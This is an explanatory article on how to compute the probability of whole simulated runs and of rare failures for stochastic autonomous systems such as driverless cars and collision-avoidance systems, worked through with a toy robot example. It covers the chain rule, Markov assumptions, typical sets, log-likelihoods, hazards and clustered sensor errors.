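# Trajectory distributions for stochastic autonomous systems: the probability of a whole run and of rare failures

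## Simulated runs, failures and a small example

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a drone or an airliner's collision avoidance equipment, is a machine or program that chooses its own actions based on sensor data. Sensors are noisy, other drivers and pilots do unexpected things, and the same action does not always have the same effect, so two trips along the same road with the same software can turn out differently. A trajectory, or run, written τ (tau), is the full record of the system's operation from start to end. A trajectory distribution describes all possible runs and how likely each one is.

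Engineers study this distribution mainly to find out how often a system will fail. They do most of this in simulation because testing an unfinished system in the real world can be too dangerous, and most such systems are too complex for a mathematical proof of safety (Corso, Moss and colleagues, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2021). But nearly every simulated run of a good system ends well. Mykel Kochenderfer, who worked on aircraft collision avoidance before moving to Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) that testers run "tons and tons of simulations" before they find even one failure.

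The common way of setting up the problem comes from two textbooks. *Policy Validation*, a chapter of *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022) by Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray, gives a short version. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, gives a longer one. It is due out on 10 November 2026, and a preprint appeared in 2025. A Stanford course, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, covers the same material, starting with how to set up a validation problem, then methods for sampling runs, and then methods for proving properties of all runs at once.

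### Why the unit is a whole run

A car's failure to brake is dangerous only if something is in front of it. Corso and colleagues observe that the requirement that a test vehicle not collide with pedestrians concerns the pedestrians as much as the vehicle. To check it, a tester has to put the vehicle and its surroundings together and watch what happens, because examining the vehicle alone is not enough.

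The timing of decisions also matters. *Policy Validation* gives the example of a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches head-on. A collision means that the other aircraft comes within 50 metres at the moment the two would meet. The best available strategy is quite safe with more than 20 seconds to go, but with only a few seconds left it cannot prevent some collisions, because an aircraft needs time to change its vertical speed. The decision that led to a collision may therefore have come much earlier, when nothing looked wrong. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 JuliaCon talk based on the newer textbook, uses a related case in which a series of sensor errors misleads the controller into a collision. A tester who scored each second separately could easily judge each error tolerable.

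Judging whole runs is difficult because there are so many possible ones. Even with only two outcomes at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ different runs.

### What a simulator does at each step

The system under test is the autonomous system whose safety the tester wants to assess. The environment is everything else, such as the road, the weather and other aircraft. The state, s, describes the situation at one moment in as much detail as the simulation needs. In the aircraft example, s consists of the altitude relative to the other aircraft, the vertical speed, the previous advice to the pilot and the time left before a possible collision.

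The system under test usually has no direct access to the state and relies on sensors, whose readings contain errors. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes one simulation step in the following order.

1. The simulator produces an observation, o, which is what the sensors report. It draws this at random from the observation model, p(o | s), the distribution of sensor reports given the true state. (The vertical bar reads "given".)
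2. The system under test chooses an action, a, according to its policy, π(a | o). A policy is a rule for acting on observations, and the rule may itself involve chance.
3. The simulator moves the world on to a next state, s′, drawn from the transition model, p(s′ | s, a). This is the distribution of the next state given the present state and the action.

The cycle then repeats from the new state. The number of steps, T, is the horizon. A run of T steps has T observations, T actions and T + 1 states, including the final state, so τ = (s₁, o₁, a₁, s₂, …, s_T, o_T, a_T, s_{T+1}). A rollout is one run that a simulator produces in this way.

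This scheme simplifies by implicitly assuming that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the policy responds only to the latest observation. Many real controllers have a memory; the agent in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the 2022 textbook, chooses its action from the whole sequence of past observations. The usual remedy is to include the memory in both the state and the policy's input. The scheme then still works, but the state gets bigger.

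Models also differ in which parts are random. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) studies cars that detect obstacles and brake, and treats only the perception system as random. Once that system has registered an obstacle, the braking and its effect on the car's speed are deterministic. This makes the calculation easier, but the model excludes crashes caused by a wet road unless someone adds that effect.

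Testers usually want some control over the randomness, so they use disturbances, which are random inputs they can set. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples. Delecki and colleagues let different components of a disturbance x affect the sensors, the system's choice of action and how the world changes. They use recorded data or expert judgement to give x a distribution that reflects how likely each disturbance is in real operation. Corso and colleagues make disturbances the only source of randomness, so a sequence of disturbances determines the whole run.

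The simulator can generate each disturbance from a random number that the tester records. If a sensor fails one time in a hundred, the simulator can draw a number between 0 and 1 and make the sensor fail whenever the number is below 0.01. Feeding in the same numbers again reproduces the same run, which is very useful when the run ended in a crash. The tester can also pick the numbers by hand to see what a failing sensor would lead to. None of this requires knowing how the system under test works inside. The tester can treat it as a black box, supplying inputs and recording outputs, which lets the approach extend to large neural networks.

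### What counts as a failure

Failure is a yes-or-no property of a run. In the aircraft example, a function of the trajectory equals 1 if the run led to a collision and 0 otherwise. Corso and colleagues define failure more generally as any violation of a written specification. One of their specifications, for near mid-air collisions, requires that two aircraft never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A run that violates this at any moment counts as a failure.

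Delecki and colleagues give every run a score and call the run a failure when the score reaches a threshold. For two aircraft, the score could rise as the closest distance between them shrinks. The score also separates near misses from runs in which nothing happened, which is a great help in searching for failures. The failure probability, μ, is the total probability of all runs whose scores reach the threshold, so neither of those kinds of run adds to it.

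The failure probability μ depends on what people choose to count as a failure, so it means little without that definition. For example, aircraft that pass 510 feet apart at the same height have not violated the specification above, but it would be odd to call that run safe in any ordinary sense.

### The robot

Real simulators are too complicated to work through by hand, so the textbooks use toy problems. In one from *Beliefs*, another chapter of the 2022 book, a carer has to guess from a baby's crying whether it is hungry. The example here is a robot moving along a path that is either clear or blocked. Its camera reports "clear" or "obstacle", and at each step the robot either goes or brakes. The numbers are invented.

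| Model | Given | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | path clear | 1 |
| Observation | path clear | camera reports "clear" | 1 |
| Observation | path blocked | camera reports "obstacle" | 0.99 |
| Observation | path blocked | camera reports "clear" | 0.01 |
| Policy | "clear" report | go | 1 |
| Policy | "obstacle" report | brake | 0.99 |
| Policy | "obstacle" report | go | 0.01 |
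| Transition | path clear, any action | path clear | 0.999 |
| Transition | path clear, any action | path blocked | 0.001 |
| Transition | path blocked, brake | path clear | 1 |
| Transition | path blocked, go | path clear | 0.9 |
| Transition | path blocked, go | collision | 0.1 |

A run fails if it contains a collision, and a collision ends the run. The shortest failing run takes two steps. In the first step, the path is clear, the camera reports "clear" and the robot goes, but the path becomes blocked. In the second step, the camera wrongly reports "clear", and the robot goes again and hits the obstacle. The robot can also crash in two steps if the camera correctly reports the obstacle in the second step but the robot goes anyway. Both runs end in the same state, but an engineer would fix them in different places because the first crash starts with a sensor error and the second with a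 bad decision.

Neither error is a failure by itself. If the robot goes when the path is blocked, nine times out of ten the path is clear by the next step and no harm results. The camera's error rate of 1 in 100 is a poor guide to how often the robot crashes, because a crash also requires the path to be blocked, which is rare, and to stay blocked at the next step. The chain rule of probability combines the numbers in the table into the probability of a complete run.

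In this simplified example, a blockage never lasts longer than one step, so the robot's camera cannot miss the same obstacle twice in a row. A real camera dazzled by low sun will probably still be dazzled a moment later, so its errors come in clusters. A model that treats those errors as independent can badly understate the chance of several in a row. Adding the sun to the robot's state would address this. *Representation*, the chapter on probability in the 2022 textbook, warns that independence saves a great deal of work but is often a poor assumption.

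### Conditional probability and density

Every row of the table except the first is a conditional probability. The probability of A given B is p(A | B) = p(A and B) / p(B). This is the fraction of B cases in which A also holds.

The probability that the camera reports "clear" given that the path is blocked is easy to confuse with the probability that the path is blocked given that the camera reports "clear". The first describes the camera and is 0.01. The second also depends on how often paths are blocked. At the robot's second step the path is blocked with probability 0.001, so a blocked path and a "clear" report occur together with probability 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The camera is always right about a clear path, so the total probability of a "clear" report at that step is 0.999 + 0.00001 = 0.99901. Dividing 0.00001 by 0.99901 gives about 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, which is about a thousand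 times smaller than the first probability. This figure would rise if the robot moved to a busier building, where paths are blocked more often.

The robot has a handful of states, each with an ordinary probability, but altitudes and speeds vary continuously. The 2022 textbook illustrates this with a number drawn evenly from the range 0 to 10. The chance that it equals any exact value, such as π, is essentially zero. Such a quantity is described by a probability density, which here is 1/10 everywhere between 0 and 10. To get a probability, one multiplies the density by the width of a small interval, or adds it up (integrates it) over a larger one. The chance that the number lies between 3 and 5 is therefore 2 × 1/10 = 1/5.

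Unlike a probability, a density can be greater than 1. For example, a number drawn uniformly from a range of width 0.1 has a density of 10 in that range. The value of a density also depends on the units, so 0.1 per metre is the same density as about 0.03 per foot. A very small or very large density for a single run therefore means little by itself.

For the robot, p(τ) is the probability of a particular run, such as one that ends in a crash. For an aircraft whose altitude and speed vary continuously, p(τ) is a density, and any exact run has probability zero. Failure is a set of runs, so its probability can be greater than zero in both cases.

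## The probability of a whole run, derived with the chain rule

The failure probability is a sum of the probabilities of many runs, so we first need the probability of one run. Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives p(A and B) = p(A) p(B | A). Applying this again to a third event C gives p(A and B and C) = p(A) p(B | A) p(C | A and B). The same pattern holds for any number of events and is called the chain rule. It also holds for densities.

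### The full history

Let hₜ stand for the history of a run up to and including the state at step t, so hₜ = (s₁, o₁, a₁, …, sₜ). Applying the chain rule in the order in which a simulator produces the events gives

p(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ p(oₜ | hₜ) p(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

where ∏ₜ means "multiply together for every step t from 1 to T". A run of T steps has 3T + 1 factors, one for the starting state and three for each step.

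This formula assumes nothing about the system. It holds even with a camera that stays dazzled, a controller with a long memory or a driver who stays angry, because each factor is conditioned on everything that has happened so far. That also makes it almost useless in practice, because nobody could collect enough data to estimate all the probabilities. At each step before a collision, the robot's path is clear or blocked, its camera gives one of two reports and it takes one of two actions, which makes eight combinations. By the tenth step there are up to 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible pasts, and an engineer would need a separate row of probabilities for each.

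### What each assumption removes

The usual remedy is to assume that most of the history doesn't matter.

If the sensor's report depends only on the current state, the observation factor p(oₜ | hₜ) simplifies to p(oₜ | sₜ), which omits all earlier states, reports and actions. This assumption rules out sensors whose errors persist and readings that arrive late.

The action factor, p(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ), simplifies to π(aₜ | oₜ), which drops the dependence on the true state and on earlier observations and actions. Dropping the true state loses no generality if the sensors are the system's only source of information, since a robot can't respond to an obstacle it can't detect. But dropping the earlier observations and actions is a real restriction, because it means the controller has no memory.

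For the next state, p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, oₜ, aₜ) simplifies to p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The present observation drops out because it affects the next state only through the action that follows. For example, a camera reading can't move an obstacle by itself. The earlier history drops out because of the Markov property. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, says this property holds if predictions from the present state and action always agree with predictions from the whole history.

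With all three assumptions in place, the formula becomes

p(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ p(oₜ | sₜ) π(aₜ | oₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This is the nominal trajectory distribution. The observation model, the policy and the transition model supply every factor after the first, and the robot's short table is enough for a run of any length. In this form, the formula uses the same three models at every step. If they change during the run, as when daylight fades, the state has to include the time of day.

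### Two ways for the robot to crash

The probabilities of the robot's two shortest crashes are easy to work out from its table.

| Factor | Obstacle missed | Obstacle seen but ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Path starts clear | 1 | 1 |
| Camera reports "clear" | 1 | 1 |
| Robot goes | 1 | 1 |
| Path becomes blocked | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Camera's second report | 0.01 ("clear") | 0.99 ("obstacle") |
| Robot goes again | 1 | 0.01 |
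| Collision | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Product | 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The two crashes are almost equally likely, at about one in a million each. The first involves a faulty camera report. The second involves a correct report followed by a bad decision, which is as rare here as a faulty report. Fixing only the camera would therefore leave about half the crash risk in place.

The two runs also contain the same states (clear, blocked, collision) and the same actions (go, go). They differ only in one camera report. A log of only the states and actions would be identical for both runs, which is a good reason to keep observations in τ.

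The two-step run in which the path stays clear has probability 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998. The run in which the camera misses the obstacle but the path clears in time has probability 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁶, which makes this near miss nine times as likely as the crash that happens if the path does not clear in time.

### Repairs when an assumption fails

Real systems often violate these assumptions. The usual fix is to add to the present state whatever part of the past still affects what happens next.

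Lee gives the example of a robot approaching a docking station. At each step its position changes by its velocity times the length of the step, plus some noise. Position and velocity together have the Markov property, but position alone doesn't, because a robot one metre from the dock and moving towards it has a different future from one moving away. Lee also suggests adding variables to the state, such as the previous command or the temperature of an actuator (a motor or other part that produces movement).

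The clustered errors of a dazzled camera can make consecutive misses much more likely. Suppose that low sun dazzles the robot's camera 2% of the time, and that the camera misses half of all obstacles when dazzled and none otherwise. On average it still misses 1%, as in the table. Now suppose the robot meets two obstacles in quick succession, while the light stays the same. If the errors were independent, the camera would miss both with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The actual probability is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times as high. The probability of the two-step crash is the same in both cases, so a tester who looked only at very short runs would not notice that the assumption of independence was wrong.

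If the state includes the camera's condition, the observation model must have a row for each combination of path and camera condition, and the transition model must describe how glare comes and goes. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) applies the same idea to actuators that break. The robot has one mode for normal operation and others for particular faults, and a table gives the probabilities of moving between modes. At each point along a planned path, the method updates the probability of every mode and sets it to zero for modes in which the robot couldn't reach the next point. The remaining probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the difference is the probability that a fault has made the path impossible.

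In many controllers, the memory is a running estimate of the state, which the controller corrects whenever a measurement arrives. *Elliptical Slice Sampling for Probabilistic Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2022) includes a controller of this kind. Its new estimate depends on the old estimate, mₜ, the last command, and the difference between the actual and expected measurements. When the state includes mₜ, the action factor becomes π(aₜ | oₜ, mₜ), and another factor describes how the memory changes.

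Sometimes the memory is a belief, a probability for each possible state given everything observed so far. The 1 in 100,000 chance that the path is blocked after a "clear" report is part of such a belief. A belief can replace the full record of observations without losing any information about the present state, if the models used to compute it are correct. Giving the controller only its last few observations and actions takes less computation. Lee points out that this may help, for example by revealing motion, but doesn't guarantee the Markov property.

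Alternatively, the action factor can keep the full history, as π(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), while the other factors stay the same. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) lets the controller use all the measurements so far, and a language model likewise generates each new piece of text based on all the text before it. This form suits black-box testing, but the physical state alone no longer determines what is likely to happen next, so any calculation that works through the states one at a time must also keep track of the history.

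Two further problems are easy to miss. A sensor reading may be stale, in which case it depends on an earlier state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends giving the policy each measurement's age and validity along with its value. This helps the controller, but the tester's model must still produce stale readings at a realistic rate, so its state has to include the older values. The same book warns that a safety layer may change the action a policy proposes before the machine carries it out. The transition model must use the action that is carried out, so a tester can either treat the safety layer as part of the policy or give it a separate factor.

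### Disturbances and shorter forms

Testers who control the randomness through disturbances need one more factor per step. Delecki and colleagues write the density as

p(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ d(xₜ | sₜ) p(oₜ | sₜ, xₜ) π(aₜ | oₜ, xₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, xₜ)

Here d(xₜ | sₜ) is the distribution of the disturbance given the present state, so a gust of wind can be more likely near a tall building, for example. The run τ now includes the disturbances.

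The new factor also assumes that earlier disturbances don't matter once the state is fixed. Real gusts can break this assumption because they last for a while. Engineers call such noise coloured, and Scher and colleagues note that enlarging the state can deal with it. For example, if each gust is nine-tenths of the last one plus a new random part, the last gust goes into the state and only the random part remains as a disturbance.

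If the disturbances supply all the randomness after the start, the other three factors in each step involve no randomness, and the density of the starting state and disturbances is p(s₁) ∏ₜ d(xₜ | sₜ). This factorization is useful later because factors that two distributions share cancel when a tester compares the distributions.

*Policy Validation* has a shorter formula, which in the notation used here is

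p(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This formula suits a system that sees the true state and always responds to it in the same way. There is no observation model, and the policy factor is 1 for the action the policy picks and 0 for any other. The zero case is easy to forget because the formula doesn't show it. If the system climbs in a state where its policy picks a descent, the run has probability zero, however plausible the aircraft's motion.

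This formula doesn't apply to the robot, because the robot sees the path through an imperfect camera and sometimes ignores its reading. We can still remove the observations by averaging over them. When the path is blocked, the robot goes with probability 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, where the first term covers a wrong reading and the second covers a correct reading that the robot ignores. A policy that uses this probability and acts directly on the state gives correct probabilities for sequences of states and actions. However, it no longer distinguishes between crashes with these two causes, so it is less useful for fixing the robot than for calculating how often it crashes.

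### Runs with no fixed end

All of these formulas stop after T steps, but a warehouse robot may have no natural last step, and whether it ever collides depends on runs of unlimited length. The product doesn't directly give the probability of such an event. For example, the probability that the path stays clear for n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For the same reason, nearly every exact sequence of events in an endless run has probability zero.

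By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, a distribution for the start and a rule for each next step determine exactly one probability distribution over endless runs that agrees with the product at every finite length. Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, describes a computer-checked proof. In this version, the rule for the next step may use the entire past, and there are no special restrictions on the kinds of states, so the theorem covers the full-history formula as well as the short one. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) uses the theorem for the more common case in which the next step depends only on the present state and action.

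For most safety testing a fixed T is enough, and the theorem mainly provides reassurance that nothing goes wrong when T becomes very large.

### Why the density of one run says little

For continuous quantities, p(τ) is often a poor measure of how ordinary a run is. Suppose that the robot's simulator decides each random outcome with a recorded random number between 0 and 1. Such a number has density 1 everywhere in its range, so every sequence of them has density 1 × 1 × … = 1, whether or not it ends in a crash. Crashes are rare because the sequences that lead to them take up little of the space of possible sequences. For the robot to hit an obstacle that its camera missed, one number must fall in an interval of width 0.001, another in an interval of width 0.01 and another in an interval of width 0.1. The sequences that meet all three conditions take up one millionth of the space, which matches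 the probability in the table.

Over a whole run, densities above 1 can multiply to a very large number. For example, suppose a run has 100 independent sensor errors, each from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The peak density of one error is 1/(0.1 × √(2π)), or about 4, so the peak density of all 100 together is about 4¹⁰⁰, which is near 10⁶⁰. This is still a valid density because the region where it is that high is extremely small.

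The effect of the units multiplies in the same way. In centimetres the standard deviation is 10, the peak density of one error is about 0.04, and the peak for the whole run is near 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Halving the simulator's time step, with an error of the same size at each step, gives 200 errors and a peak near 10¹²⁰ in metres. Comparing the densities of a short run and a long one therefore makes little sense, which is a problem when a collision ends a run early.

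Which run has the highest density depends on how one describes the runs. Lee gives a common way of keeping a robot's random commands within its limits. The software draws a number z from a Gaussian and applies the tanh function, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The density of the command is the density of z divided by the slope of tanh at z. If z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its density is highest at 0, which gives a command in the middle of the range. But the density of the command is highest at about 0.96 and −0.96, close to the limits, because tanh crowds many values of z together there. Both descriptions still give the same probability for any range of commands.

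If two runs have the same length and description, the ratio of their densities shows how much more often the system would land very close to one than to the other. A single run's densities under two distributions can also be compared fairly, because the units cancel.

### The likeliest run is not a typical one

Even with sensible units and a fixed length, the most likely run may look nothing like a typical one. Over 10,000 steps, the robot's most likely run is the one in which the path never becomes blocked, which has probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A typical run of that length has around ten blockages because, although each particular arrangement of ten blockages is far less likely than none at all, there are a great many such arrangements.

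Bob Carpenter gives a more extreme example in a case study for Stan, a program for statistical modelling. He considers 100 attempts, each with an 80% chance of success. The most likely sequence is 100 successes in a row, which is about 10¹² times as likely as any particular sequence with 80 successes and 20 failures. But when Carpenter simulated a million sets of 100 attempts, none had more than 96 successes. About 5 × 10²⁰ different sequences have 80 successes and 20 failures, and their combined probability is about 10%.

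The same thing happens with continuous noise. For 100 independent noises x₁, …, x₁₀₀, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the natural logarithm of the density is

log p = −50 log(2π) − ½(x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²)

The density is highest when every noise is exactly zero, where log p is about −91.9. But each squared noise averages 1, so in a typical draw the last term is about −50 and log p is about −141.9. The density of the all-zero run is therefore about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times that of a typical run. Even so, the chance that a draw has log p within 1 of its maximum is about 10⁻⁶⁵. If the 100 noises are treated as a point in 100-dimensional space, nearly all draws lie about √100 = 10 units from the origin. There is far more volume at that distance than near the origin, which more than makes up for the lower density.

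Statisticians call the region where log p is close to its average the typical set. Its distance from the peak depends on the number of noises. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, gives an example with ten noises instead of 100. The peak value of log p is −9.19 and the average is about −14.18. The highest value among 10,000 simulated draws came quite close to the peak, at −9.62. A band around the average wide enough to hold 99% of draws also includes the peak, but with 100 noises it doesn't. The warning therefore matters most for long runs with many sources of noise, as in most simulations of cars and aircraft.

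A tester who switches off all the noise to see how the system normally behaves is looking at a run that will practically never occur. This may still be a useful check that the software works, but it's a poor test of ordinary operation. The same reasoning applies to spotting odd runs in a log. If each run is judged by its distance from the average run, the noise-free run looks the most normal of all. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) proposes using typicality to detect outliers instead, and by that standard a noise-free run is very suspicious.

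### Why software adds logarithms

Most scientific software also can't store positive numbers above about 10³⁰⁸ or below about 10⁻³²⁴. Densities like 10⁶⁰ and 10⁻¹⁴⁰ fit within those limits, but longer runs can exceed them. With 300 sensor errors measured in centimetres, the peak density is about 10⁻⁴²⁰, which the computer rounds to zero. With 600 errors measured in metres, it's about 10³⁶⁰, which the computer treats as infinite. If a program needs the ratio of two densities and both have rounded to zero, it divides zero by zero.

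The solution is to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log p(τ) = log p(s₁) + ∑ₜ [log p(oₜ | sₜ) + log π(aₜ | oₜ) + log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

Engineers usually call this sum the log-likelihood of the run. For the 300 errors in centimetres, its peak value is about −966, which a computer handles easily. To compare two densities, the program subtracts one logarithm from the other. A factor of zero becomes minus infinity in the sum, so a run that is impossible under the model stays impossible whatever the other terms are.

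The sum also shows where a run became unlikely. For the crash in which the camera missed the obstacle, the blocked path contributes −6.9, the camera's error −4.6 and the collision −2.3, for a total of −13.8. All the other terms are zero. In a run with thousands of steps, an engineer can likewise pick out the few large negative terms, although with continuous quantities the size of each term again depends on the units.

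Lee also uses the sum for training. To improve a policy, an engineer may want to know how a small change in its settings would alter the log-likelihood of a run that has already happened. The terms for the starting state and the transitions don't contain those settings, so they drop out of the calculation, as do the terms for an observation model that doesn't depend on the settings. Only the policy terms remain, so the engineer can calculate the effect without a formula for how the world behaves.

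## From single runs to the probability of failure

The failure probability μ adds up the probabilities of all the runs that fail. If F is the set of failing runs, then

μ = ∑ p(τ), summed over every τ in F

For continuous quantities, the sum becomes an integral of the density over F. Unlike the density of a single run, μ does not depend on the units or on how one describes the runs.

Over two steps, the robot has only two failing runs. In one, its camera misses the obstacle, and in the other, the robot ignores a correct report. Adding their probabilities gives μ = 10⁻⁶ + 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.99 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 500,000.

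The failure distribution describes the runs that fail. It leaves out every safe run and divides the probabilities of the others by μ, so that they add up to 1:

p(τ | failure) = p(τ) / μ if τ is in F, and 0 otherwise

For the robot, the missed obstacle accounts for 50.3% of this distribution and the ignored report for 49.7%. An engineer needs μ to know how often the robot crashes and the failure distribution to know why. Repairing the system changes both. With a perfect camera, μ falls to 1.00 × 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ that the ignored report contributed before, because the robot now sees the obstacles it used to miss and ignores 1 in 100 of those too.

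Delecki and colleagues study a controller that balances a pendulum upright while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall to either side, so the failure distribution has two separate parts, and a search may find only one of them. Larger systems can fail in many unrelated ways. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists this as one of three obstacles to learning a failure distribution, along with the rarity of failures and the huge number of possible runs.

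Because μ is a sum, engineers can split F into groups that don't overlap and work on each group separately. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) does this for crashes caused by perception errors. Each group combines a dangerous situation with a pattern of errors. For example, a car waiting to turn left across traffic misjudges the speed of an oncoming car over several camera frames. By the chain rule, the probability of the group is the probability of the situation, times the probability of the error pattern in that situation, times the probability of a crash given both. If the total is held fixed, a higher risk in one group requires a lower risk in another.

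The budget also needs an allowance for crashes that fit none of the groups. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the groups on a US government catalogue of situations that lead to crashes. The catalogue covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6% for everything else. But those crashes involved human drivers, and driverless cars may crash in ways that people don't.

### How risk accumulates

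Longer runs have more chances to fail. Let λₜ be the probability that a run fails at step t, given that it has not failed before. Statisticians call this the hazard. A run that survives T steps has to survive each of them in turn, so the chain rule gives

probability of no failure = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T)

and μ is 1 minus this product. The formula does not assume that the steps are independent, because each λₜ already takes survival up to that point into account.

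The robot's hazard is zero at the first step, when the path is clear, and 1.99 × 10⁻⁶ at the second. After that it stays at about 1.988 × 10⁻⁶, slightly lower because a path blocked at one step is never blocked at the next, which makes blockages a little rarer than 1 in 1,000. Over 100 steps, the failure probability is about 1.97 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000.

When the hazards add up to a small total, that sum is close to the failure probability. The sum never underestimates the probability, but it can greatly overestimate it. Over a million steps, the robot's hazards add up to 1.99, which is too large to be a probability, while the product formula gives a failure probability of 0.86. When the hazard is constant, the chance of survival shrinks by the same factor at every step. Researchers have also fitted this pattern to AI agents working on long tasks.

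A collision risk of about 1 in 5,000 per run adds up to an average of about 197 collisions a day if a company's robots make a million 100-step runs a day. This average holds even if the runs influence one another, but the daily variation depends on whether they are independent. If they are, most days will have within about 30 collisions of the average. If all the robots receive the same software updates, one bad update could cause thousands of collisions in a day, and the long-run average could still be 197 if many other days had few.

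The same arithmetic applies to cars. According to Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, a driverless car would need fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour to match the average driver in Germany. A fleet driving a million hours a day at exactly that rate would have ten accidents a day.

A car's hazard also changes from moment to moment. Popov and colleagues describe a drive as a random sequence of eight situations, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving fast or slowly, and whether it has to brake for something ahead. An accident can begin only in the four situations that require braking, where the car may detect the danger in time, detect it late or miss it. Once an accident happens, the simulated drive stops, as the robot's run does.

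They estimate how often the car moves between situations from recordings of human drivers. While driving fast between intersections, for example, a car switches to braking at a rate of about 171 times an hour. If it fails to detect a danger there, an average of 0.8 seconds passes before it either has an accident or detects the danger late. They assume that the chance of leaving a situation does not depend on how long the car has been in it. This keeps the model simple but is probably wrong for braking, since a car that has been braking for several seconds is more likely to stop braking soon than one that has just begun.

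### When multiplying step probabilities misleads

The product formula is correct whenever each factor is conditioned on the past. Multiplying average error rates instead can give the wrong probability.

Suppose a camera misses 1 frame in 100. If its errors are independent, the probability that it misses ten frames in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Now suppose one camera in 10,000 is faulty and misses every frame. The probability that a randomly chosen camera misses ten frames in a row is then about 10⁻⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times as high.

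Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the problem. The faulty cameras raise the average miss rate only from 1% to 1.01%. An engineer who tests 100 cameras thoroughly has a 99% chance of picking no faulty ones.

If c stands for a condition that lasts for the whole run, such as a fault or bad light, the correct formula for k misses in a row is

P(k misses) = ∑ p(c) m(c)ᵏ, summed over every condition c

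where p(c) is the probability of the condition and m(c) is the miss rate under it. This assumes that the misses are independent once the condition is fixed. As k grows, the condition with the highest miss rate dominates the sum, however rare it is. The sum is also never smaller than the kth power of the average miss rate. Someone who averages first and multiplies afterwards will therefore never overestimate the risk of repeated misses, and will usually underestimate it.

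Salay and colleagues also sum over conditions, and their example shows why the conditions need separate treatment. Rain may disturb a car's estimate of an oncoming car's position, but the errors in different frames can reasonably be treated as independent. But if the oncoming car's surface reflects light in a way that interferes with the sensor, the error will recur in every frame.

Whether this matters depends on how many errors it takes to cause a failure. A single miss is enough for the robot to crash. If one robot in 10,000 had a camera that missed every obstacle, it would crash about 50 times as often as the others, but the fleet would have only about one extra collision a day. For a car that fails only after ten missed frames, nearly all the risk would come from the faulty cameras.

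*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle that its sensors sometimes failed to detect. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. Even at a low rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short enough. A tester therefore needs to know how long the gaps last, as well as the detection rate, to judge how safe the car is.

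Long-lasting errors can also be harder for a safety monitor to catch. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) tests a monitor that checks whether an object's reported position is plausible. In one experiment, the monitor caught more than 95% of brief position errors larger than 0.4 metres. It caught a smaller share when the experimenters introduced errors more often, because the errors then lasted for several frames. Multiplying the sensor's overall error rate by the monitor's overall failure rate would therefore underestimate the risk, because the monitor is worst at catching the most harmful errors.

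Sometimes multiplying averages does little damage. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates how many serious perception errors could make the vehicle itself fail. (MTBF stands for "mean time between failures".) For three speed ranges, it multiplies the share of driving in that range by the probability of a potentially dangerous traffic situation there:

0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 ≈ 0.20

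So if errors are equally common at all speeds, about one in five could cause a failure. The paper concedes that this assumption may not be entirely true, but even if every error occurred in the most dangerous of the three ranges, the fraction would rise only to 0.31. Each failure here needs one error in one situation, so a wrong assumption can't compound as it does over ten frames.

### One extreme disturbance or many mild ones

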